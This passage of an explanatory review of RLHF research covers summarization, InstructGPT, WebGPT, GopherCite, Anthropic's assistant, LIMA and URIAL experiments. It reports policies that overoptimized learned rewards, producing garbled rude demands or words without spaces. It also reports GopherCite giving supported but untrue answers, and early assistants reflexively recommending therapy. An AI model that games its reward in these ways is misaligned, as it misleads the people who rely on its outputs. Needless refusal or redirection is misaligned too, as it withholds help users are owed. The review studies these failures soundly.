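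A win rate doesn't measure how good the winning summary is, and some of the authors' summaries were jokes, so labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the authors' own summaries. The RLHF model improved on SFT on every measure, most of all on coverage.

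OpenAI wrote that the models had "likely not reached human-level performance", because the reference summaries were not the best that people could write, and noted that the models still produced inaccurate summaries. A forum thread about the work, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, makes the same point about the references. It also includes the objection that the labelers who judged the final models seem to have been the same ones whose choices were used to train them.

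Ziegler and colleagues had called this arrangement perilous, but it is less so here because the labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The win rates therefore also reflect, to some extent, what the researchers wanted. But the researchers had taught the labelers their own idea of a good summary, so we can't tell from the results whether an outside reader would have made the same choices.

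### News articles without news training

Stiennon and colleagues then had the policies summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles. The human data and reinforcement learning had used only Reddit posts, although the models had seen news during pretraining. The articles are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a very different style.

The policies' news summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made them awkward to compare in pairs, so labelers rated them on the 7-point scale instead. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, and clearly better than a model fine-tuned only on Reddit summaries. OpenAI reported that, after adjusting for length, the RLHF model's summaries scored higher than the human-written references.

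Labelers preferred even the first three sentences of the article to this dataset's reference summaries, so beating the references is weak evidence of quality. The comparison with the Reddit SFT model is more informative. Both models had learned from Reddit and neither had trained on news summaries, so the advantage must come from the feedback training, and it can't be only a better fit to Reddit. The policy apparently learned something about summaries in general from the labelers' choices, such as which facts to include.

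### What the reward model learned

The researchers trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a five-point gain would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a model about seven times as large. Because labels were expensive, using a larger model was often the cheaper way to improve accuracy.

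The researchers also tested which differences the reward models could detect. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the reward models preferred the edited version about 80% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries. This is the error in "I kept my deposit, can landlord sue?", which gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. The reward models chose the original more than 90% of the time.

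The reward model had learned that longer summaries tend to win, and it relied on this too much. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only about 63% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model will learn the same bias, so the final summaries may be longer than the labelers' preferences justify.

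The larger reward model had never trained on news articles, but it agreed with labelers on them about two thirds of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other.

ROUGE did much worse at predicting labelers' preferences. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from SFT models, and about 50%, which is chance, when both came from RLHF models. On the RLHF pairs, the supervised models' log-probabilities, which SFT maximizes, also fell to chance or below, while the reward model still agreed with labelers about 62% of the time. Word overlap can separate broken summaries from passable ones, but it can't identify the better of two decent summaries, so a developer using ROUGE at that stage would be choosing between models at random.

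Stiennon and colleagues also optimized ROUGE without reinforcement learning, using best-of-n sampling, which draws n summaries from the same model and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing by ROUGE helped a little at first, but the improvement stopped sooner and at a much lower quality than when they chose by reward model. Paulus and colleagues' unreadable summaries could in principle have been the fault of their training algorithm, but ROUGE was a poor objective here even without such an algorithm.

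### Optimizing too hard

The reward model could also be over-optimized. The researchers trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, so each moved further from the SFT model to increase its reward model score. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

At first, labelers liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. The best policies wrote summaries with about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the human references. Past that point, the reward model kept predicting improvement while labelers liked the summaries less and less, and in the end its predictions were negatively correlated with their choices.

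The worst policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model. Over a 48-token summary, this is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token in the policy's summaries was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. One post came from a 28-year-old snowboarder who wondered if he was too old to start gymnastics. In the policy's summary, he is putting it off, "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise", and the summary closes with a rude demand to change "this" policy. Summaries of quite different posts ended with nearly the same demand. Labelers are unlikely to have favored that phrase. Probably nothing like it was in the reward model's training data, but the reward model happened to score it highly, and so training led the policy to produce it.

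The curve comes from an earlier version of the reward model, so the exact turning point doesn't carry over to the final one. Its shape matters more, because it shows that better labels did not remove overoptimization. A developer who watches only the reward model's score can't see where quality starts to fall, so someone has to keep reading the summaries or paying people to judge them.

### The missing baseline

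The experiment did not compare RLHF and SFT on equal terms, as the researchers acknowledged. The SFT models imitated whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the RLHF policies learned from tens of thousands of judgments by trained, supervised and well-paid people. If those people had spent the same hours writing good summaries, SFT on those summaries might have done just as well. Stiennon and colleagues did not test this because collecting that many summaries would have cost too much.

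This gap matters for the mismatch claim. The large SFT model's 43% win rate shows the effect of imitating mediocre examples, which is a mismatch of content. Showing that imitation itself is the problem would require training the model on good examples.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran a version of the missing comparison the following year. They had the same trained labelers both write summaries of passages from novels and compare summaries written by a model. They then trained 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on different mixtures of the two:

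- With 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons, RLHF did about as well as SFT on 10,000 written summaries.
- With 10,000 of each, RLHF did significantly better than SFT on 20,000 written summaries.

Comparisons were also faster to collect. Writing a summary took a labeler about 6.5 minutes including reading time, and a comparison took about 1.8 minutes, partly because labelers compared three summaries of the same passage at once. In the second case, the RLHF labels therefore took about 1,400 hours and the SFT labels about 2,200.

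RLHF still outperformed SFT when the examples were good and both methods used the same number of labels, at least for this task and model size, but only once the model was already fairly competent. With fewer labels, a comparison was about as useful as a written summary, and its only advantage was that it cost less.

### Summaries of whole books

That comparison was a side experiment for Wu and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know how to use human feedback when the labeler can't check the output. A Reddit post takes a minute or two to read, but their labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it.

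The researchers therefore broke the job up. Software splits a book into about 200 passages on average, each around 600 tokens long. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary is left. At every level the labeler sees only the text the model saw, either a passage or a set of summaries, and judges the output against it. The training is otherwise the same as before. To deal with the preference for length, the researchers asked labelers how well each summary used the number of words it had, and found that length then made little difference to the ratings.

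They tested the result on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, none of which the models had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. At 175 billion parameters, the RLHF models were significantly better than the SFT model. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, scores that labelers also gave to some human summaries. On average, however, the model's summaries were far worse than the human ones.

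Many of the faults came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model's summary says he is proposing marriage. The chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage. Mistakes like this pass into the higher-level summaries, where labelers cannot catch them because they compare each summary only with the ones below it. The book summary could therefore be wrong even if the labels were good answers to the question asked.

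The summaries also tended to read as lists of events. A commenter in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* found that the model's summary of *Frankenstein* got the plot mostly right but left out the moral, about a scientist who meddles with powers he can't control. Feedback on one passage at a time probably wouldn't reward a model for noticing the point of the whole book.

More training did not reliably help. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain why, and could not rule out a bug or bad luck in the training run. They had also considered starting each new round from the previous RLHF policy, but repeated reinforcement learning made the outputs less varied, and at one point the model strongly favored summaries that began by stating that a character "reflects". They went back to starting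 every round from the latest SFT model.

### An open reproduction

OpenAI published the Reddit comparisons but not most of its models, and for some years outside researchers had trouble reproducing its results. Huang and colleagues succeeded in 2024 using OpenAI's comparisons and Pythia, a family of openly available pretrained models. They trained every model size with four random seeds, a check that Ziegler and colleagues could not afford with human labels.

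One example shows how their smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, summarized the same post at each stage of training. In the post, a 22-year-old who lives with a girlfriend of five years has developed feelings for a friend and asks how to stop thinking about this person. The base model again produced the wrong form of text. After "TL;DR:", it repeated the post's title, wrote "A:" as if answering a question on a forum, and got stuck repeating that "you" are not in a relationship. The SFT model wrote a proper one-line summary but left out the girlfriend. The RLHF model mentioned the five-year relationship, the new feelings and the request for help. A larger reward model scored the three outputs −6.7, −3.4 and 2.9, and the poster's own summary −1.7.

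The general pattern matched the 2020 results. Larger reward models were more accurate, gaining about two points per doubling of size, and larger policies beat the authors' summaries more often. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time.

These win rates are not comparable to the 61% and 70% from 2020, because the judge was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rather than a person. GPT-3.5 may also have favored longer summaries, since a change to the training that made the summaries shorter also made them win less often. Its choices did not always match the human comparisons either. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with labelers on about 63% of held-out pairs but with GPT-3.5 on only about 40%. For the largest reward models, the figures were about 69% and 77%. The reproduction is therefore good evidence that the training works outside OpenAI, but weaker evidence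 about how much people would like the results.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs also reproduced the overoptimization. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85 nats. Their reward was higher than that of the other runs of that size, even with the KL penalty subtracted, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that the policy had started to run words together without spaces.

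## Extension to instructions, dialogue and question answering

The policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained could only summarize. To add tasks such as writing letters or suggesting recipes, developers would have had to collect new comparisons, train a new reward model and run reinforcement learning again for each one. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues removed this limit by putting the task into the input. The input $x$ became whatever a user typed, such as "Summarize this post in one sentence" followed by the tenant's post, or "Write a polite letter asking my landlord to return the deposit".

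The equations stay the same, but the reward model's task is harder because it has to take the instruction into account. A good one-line summary of a dispute, for example, is useless to someone who asked for a letter. If the reward model learns to judge responses this way even for instructions that labelers never saw, RLHF becomes a general method, because one policy can then handle tasks that nobody planned for.

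### How InstructGPT was trained

The researchers needed a large and varied set of instructions, but customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts, some based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early model on the labelers' responses and let customers try it on a web page called the Playground. Most later prompts came from there. Nearly 46% of them asked for new text, such as a story, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary. More than 96% of the data was in English.

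About 40 contractors did the labeling, after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content. Training had three stages:

- **SFT:** Labelers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
- **Reward model:** For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst.
- **PPO:** The policy responded to 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored the responses. This stage used no new labels.

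Ranking $K$ outputs gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. These comparisons overlap, because each output appears in $K-1$ of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model trained on the same output up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted. They solved this by handling all the comparisons for one prompt in the same update:

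$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The sum covers every pair in which the labeler ranked $y_w$ above $y_l$. The network scores each of the nine outputs once instead of processing the 36 pairs separately, which saves computation. Policies of all sizes learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable.

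### Results on customers' prompts

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A bare instruction puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested it with a prefix of worked examples (few-shot use). Two of the researchers spent an hour each competing to write the best prefix, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71% against GPT-3 with this prefix. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the prefix roughly halved the gap. One would expect such an improvement if much of GPT-3's trouble lay in its default behavior, but a sizable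 gap remained with this prefix.

The published samples again show GPT-3 continuing a prompt instead of responding to it. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt was a question about the purpose of a list in some Python code. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of other attempts. InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite right. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference but did not select among the outputs. French and code were both rare in the fine-tuning data, so InstructGPT had apparently learned something about following instructions that carried over to them.

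The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which restate standard language-processing tasks as instructions. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole lead, because the SFT model, trained on 13,000 prompts, also did slightly better than both. The researchers attributed the gap to the choice of tasks. Public collections favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

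In closed tasks, where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models also added unsupported information less often than GPT-3 (21% of outputs compared with 41%).

InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias, and it scored as more biased when instructed to be respectful. With the same instruction, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without it there was no difference. When instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT followed the instruction more reliably, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

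InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward responses that expressed uncertainty.

### The alignment tax

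Training on customers' prompts made the policy worse at some other tasks. After PPO, it scored below GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when it is trained to do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers would be tempted to use models without this training if the tax was high.

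Their repair was to add the pretraining objective to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The first part of the objective is the usual penalized reward, with the SFT model as $\rho$. The second part rewards the policy for predicting passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, weighted by $\gamma$. Adding this second part reduced the drops in performance on all the benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and labelers liked the outputs about as much as before. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

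A stronger KL penalty worked less well, cutting the reward considerably and never fully restoring the scores on DROP and SQuAD. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely call on. The pretraining term covers every kind of text in the pretraining data. However, it also restores a little of the objective that RLHF was meant to correct, and the researchers acknowledged that it may make undesirable behavior more likely if the pretraining data contains such behavior.

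The tax does not appear in every model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of seven sizes without a pretraining term. The small models lost ability, but the two largest, with about 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on every benchmark in the set except TriviaQA. Size alone can't explain the difference from InstructGPT, which was larger still and did show a tax. The two groups used mostly different benchmarks, but both used HellaSwag, where the two largest Anthropic models improved and InstructGPT, before any repair, got worse. The groups also used different starting models and human data, so the cause is unclear.

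In Anthropic's experiments, RLHF on ordinary conversations improved the largest models' Python programming, although the human data contained hardly any code. Showing the base coding model a couple of examples worked slightly better than RLHF. When the prompt contained buggy code, which tends to make a model write more bugs, the RLHF models did no better than the models they had started from.

### Whose preferences the model learns

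Ziegler and colleagues had warned against judging a policy with the labelers who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. The researchers also split their training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on.

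InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of particular labelers. But the held-out labelers came from the same two hiring companies as the others, so the test provides no evidence about people with very different backgrounds.

The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, who settled doubtful cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers determined the tasks, and for most of the project OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, without knowing where the output would be used.

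Labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money the researchers had most of them judged by only one person each. The data therefore rarely shows which prompts divide people. The researchers pointed out that the average preference may be the wrong target even where it is known, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group. They claimed only to have shown that RLHF can fit a model to the preferences of a specific group for a specific use. A reward that covers all kinds of instructions can still represent the preferences of fairly few people.

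### Answers with sources

Checking a factual answer may take a labeler an hour of research, much longer than checking whether a story has a frog in it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by having the model collect evidence. GPT-3 wrote commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages in a text-only web browser, then wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited the quotes. Labelers mainly judged whether the sources supported the answer, which is easier and leads to less disagreement than judging whether the answer is true.

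Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons of the model's answers. Their best system had 175 billion parameters and used SFT on the demonstrations, followed by best-of-n sampling with 64 answers per question. It did not use reinforcement learning, and adding it to this system helped little. The results therefore support learning a reward from people, but not the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.

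Labelers preferred this system's answers over those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not normally outperform them, so the researchers credited the human feedback. They acknowledged that imitation alone could also produce this result if the model were more consistent than the people it copied.

The win rate against the highest-voted Reddit answers was 69%. For this test, the researchers removed the citations and gave new contractors only minimal instructions. The researchers still considered the 56% result more meaningful, because the contractors had no references for checking facts, the model's style still differed from that of Reddit users, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few careless answers.

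Nakano and colleagues also tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. One answer, based on a poor source, was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers warned that this training rewards a model for picking quotes that labelers find convincing, even if those quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

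Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built a similar system, GopherCite, based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The software sends the user's question to Google and shows the model long stretches of the pages it finds, so the model does not browse. The model then writes an answer with one supporting quote, which the software restricts to words that occur in the source. This prevents the model from making up quotes, a simple kind of deception. Anthropic's crowdworkers often missed such deception, since they tended to prefer responses with web links even when the links did not work.

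Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to support it. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. Human-written reference answers to the factual questions scored 83.5%.

Raters preferred GopherCite to the reference answers 49.5% of the time and to top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. The 90% margins of error are between seven and eight points, so the comparison with the reference answers is a tie, and the one with Reddit answers could be a tie or a modest loss.

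The reward model also helped decide when GopherCite should not answer. GopherCite could reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to factual questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 questions were plausible and supported. Kalai and colleagues later recommended this kind of abstention.

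On TruthfulQA, however, the feedback brought almost no improvement. A version of GopherCite with SFT and best-of-16 gave truthful and informative answers 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Gopher itself. Yet raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been harder to support, because few web pages would include a statement that Red Bull does not make wings grow. The raters had rewarded answers with supporting quotes, so the policy learned to give them, but on these questions a supporting quote did not ensure that the answer was true.

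### A conversational assistant

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in open-ended conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that gave two possible responses at each turn. In conversations where they wanted help, they chose the more helpful response. In others, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as advice on robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful response. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% for the summarization labelers.

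A reward that covers every request has to balance aims that can conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, as did one trained only on harmlessness data at predicting helpfulness choices. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially for larger reward models. But some early policies wrongly recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

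The researchers traced this to how they had collected the data. Flatly refusing harmful requests is easy to learn and scores well, while being helpful takes more skill. Because crowdworkers had picked the worse response in the harmful conversations, the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good replies, such as explaining why the request is harmful. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly corrected the problem.

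This project also provided better evidence for the value of collecting fresh data than Ziegler and colleagues had. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and policy roughly once a week and collected new comparisons on the latest policies' outputs. They then compared two policies whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons used only the starting model's outputs. The other was split evenly among the starting model's outputs, outputs chosen by best-of-n, and outputs from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

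Finally, Bai and colleagues hired writers to compose ideal conversations with an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's responses to the writers' 56% of the time. The researchers urged caution because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions". They also generated 17 responses from two versions of the model and used the one that the reward model ranked in the middle, rather than a single random response. When they questioned the assistant themselves, it answered that five is greater than seven, then contradicted itself when challenged.

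### Translation and creative writing

For translation, researchers often replace labelers with neural metrics, networks that score translations automatically. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) used such metrics to decide which of two translations a model should learn to prefer, then had human reviewers check 200 of the English-to-Spanish pairs. The reviewers agreed with the metrics' choice in 112 cases, disagreed in 66 and saw no difference in 22. The metrics are therefore a usable but noisy signal.

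*Mending the Holes* (2026) warned that a policy can exploit neural metrics with imperfect translations, so it also used human annotators to evaluate its reinforcement-learning method. The annotators compared translations from the trained model with those from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an existing multilingual model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, rated the two equal in 34%, and preferred LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca in the remaining 24%. From English to Kannada, an Indian language, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. These are clear gains, but the comparison does not show how much a reward learned from people would contribute.

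Creative writing has no correct answer for a metric to approximate, so a learned reward seems a natural choice. *RLMR* (2025) trained such a reward on 200,000 pairs of responses in which people had picked the better response. It combined the reward with a second language model that checks whether a text meets every explicit requirement in the prompt, and reported better overall results than two baseline methods.

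Such a reward may be less accurate on new stories. In *LitBench* (2025), the best reward model agreed with human preferences on 78% of test pairs, but on newly generated stories it agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The lower figure matters more for RLHF because a policy in training is always writing new stories. Optimizing hard against a reward that is right only 60% of the time could easily produce stories that score well but please few readers.

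### Where the gains are large and why they can't be ranked

The table lists the main human comparisons. The WebGPT and GopherCite studies counted a tie as half a win, while the translation study reported ties separately.

| Task | Compared with | Judges | Win rate | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | GPT-3, bare prompt | Project's labelers | 85% | A better prompt closes much of the gap |
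| Instructions (same study) | GPT-3 with worked examples | Project's labelers | 71% | Only one prefix, from a short search |
| Instructions (same study) | Models tuned on FLAN and T0 | Project's labelers | 78% and 79% | Test prompts resemble InstructGPT's training prompts |
| Questions, with browsing (Nakano and colleagues) | Human demonstrators | Labelers with detailed instructions | 56% | Best-of-64, no reinforcement learning |
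| Questions, with browsing (same study) | Top Reddit answers | New contractors with minimal instructions | 69% | No sources shown, and many weak Reddit answers |
| Factual questions, with quotes (Menick and colleagues) | Reference answers | Paid raters | 49.5% | 115 questions; no reinforcement learning |
| ELI5 questions, with quotes (same study) | Top Reddit answers with links | Paid raters | 42.9% | 121 questions, chosen for good human answers |
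| Dialogue (Bai and colleagues) | Hired writers | Crowdworkers | 56% | Easy prompts |
| Translation (*Mending the Holes*) | Existing multilingual model | Human annotators | 42% and 51% | Ties, 34% and 39%, counted separately |
| Creative writing (*LitBench*) | – | People's preferences between stories | None; 78% agreement | Tests a reward model, not a policy |

Human feedback produces the largest gains over pretrained models that receive only an instruction. The gains shrink when the pretrained model gets a good prompt, and they are small or absent when the comparison is with a capable person doing the same task. Human feedback did little or nothing to reduce social bias, make GopherCite more truthful or improve programming from buggy code. In each case, the labelers' choices contained little information about the behavior. For example, crowdworkers who never discuss code are unlikely to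 teach a model to stop copying bugs.

Each win rate in the table depends on the opponent as well as the model, so the table does not rank tasks by how well RLHF suits them. InstructGPT scored 85% and 71% against the same GPT-3 with different prompts. WebGPT scored 69% and GopherCite 42.9% against top Reddit answers to ELI5 questions, but Menick and colleagues warned that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. They used only Reddit answers that contained links, which are better than average, and left the model's source in its answer, while Nakano and colleagues removed the citations. The raters and questions also differed.

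Results also depend on what judges are asked. Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful and honest response, whereas *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) told raters to consider only how creative the ideas were and to ignore length. Given the same two texts, judges could easily pick a different winner under each instruction. The treatment of ties matters too. If ties counted as half a win, as they did for WebGPT, the 42% for translation would be 59%, turning an apparent loss into a win.

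Win rates may be inconsistent even within one study. Bai and colleagues compared both the helpful and harmless model and a version trained only for helpfulness with the hired writers. The helpfulness-only version won just 51% of the time, which did not match the ranking of the two models in ordinary conversations, probably because the writers' prompts differed from those crowdworkers usually wrote. To find out which tasks benefit most from RLHF, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it, using the same kind of judges, the same treatment of ties, and prompts that represent each task fairly.

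## Experiments that separate reinforcement learning from other training

InstructGPT's training combined SFT, a reward model and PPO, so its 85% win rate against GPT-3 doesn't show how much each step contributed. If most of the improvement came from imitating demonstrations in SFT, developers could skip the other two steps. If most of it came from the human comparisons used to train the reward model, there might be a way to use them that takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Several groups tested these possibilities by leaving steps out.

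### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMa, a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model, on exactly 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from the web, so the web does contain good task outputs, but finding them took heavy selection. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers kept only top-rated answers and dropped any that were short, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. From Reddit's general question forum,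 they took test questions but no answers, because the popular answers were often jokes.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65% of prompts. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose response they preferred on the other 57%.

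The most striking comparison, between LIMA and DaVinci003, doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF because the two models also had different pretraining. LIMA may have won because LLaMa was the better pretrained model. A clean test would compare LIMA with and without RLHF, which Zhou and colleagues did not do.

Their tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa are better controlled. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the model's average score by half a point on a six-point scale, with ChatGPT as the judge. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no improvement, so for imitation the choice of examples mattered far more than their number.

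Zhou and colleagues also noticed that as fine-tuning went on, LIMA gave less and less probability to held-out Stack Exchange answers, which normally means a model is getting worse. Yet ChatGPT rated its responses more highly. The researchers stopped trusting likelihood and picked the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts, separate from the 300 test prompts. This bears on the mismatch of objective, because it shows that likelihood can be a poor guide to quality even when the examples are good.

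### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left out fine-tuning altogether. They first measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, respond to 1,000 prompts. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly related to style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

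This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the measurement makes the base model look better by having it continue text that the chat model has already written. A response of 250 tokens would contain about 20 that the base model ranked below its top three, and any one of them can change the rest of the response. For example, a base model that starts with another question never reaches the answer. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of responses, which is consistent with the two models differing in the form of their responses.

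They then wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three examples of good responses. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the outputs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

| How the model was used | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 70B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, request in a simple template | 2.90 | 3.33 | – |
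| Base model with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.74 | 4.63 |
| Developer's fine-tuned version | 4.47 (RLHF) | 4.67 (RLHF) | 4.44 (SFT) |

A prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest model and slightly reversed it for the other two. Ouyang and colleagues got a weaker result when they gave GPT-3 worked examples, which only halved its deficit against InstructGPT. The later base models were stronger, and Lin and colleagues had worked harder on the style of their examples.

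The main weakness of the argument is that developers had already learned from human feedback that people like this style. The researchers modeled URIAL's examples on ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose responses people found better organized and more engaging, and adapted its instructions from Llama-2-chat. The experiment shows that a base model can produce such responses when a prompt asks for them, but not that anyone would have known what to ask for without the feedback.

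Lin and colleagues thought programming, mathematics and software agents might still need fine-tuning instead of URIAL. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using later models. It argued that although much of the difference between base and fine-tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, reasoning ability may be less superficial.

### Reinforcement learning without human comparisons

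Programming gives a fairly direct test because a model's tone doesn't affect whether its programs run. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Code Llama, a family of programming models, on a collection of problems called APPS. The PPO reward was 10 if a program passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise, so it involved no human judgment. The table shows the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

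| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 32.8% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
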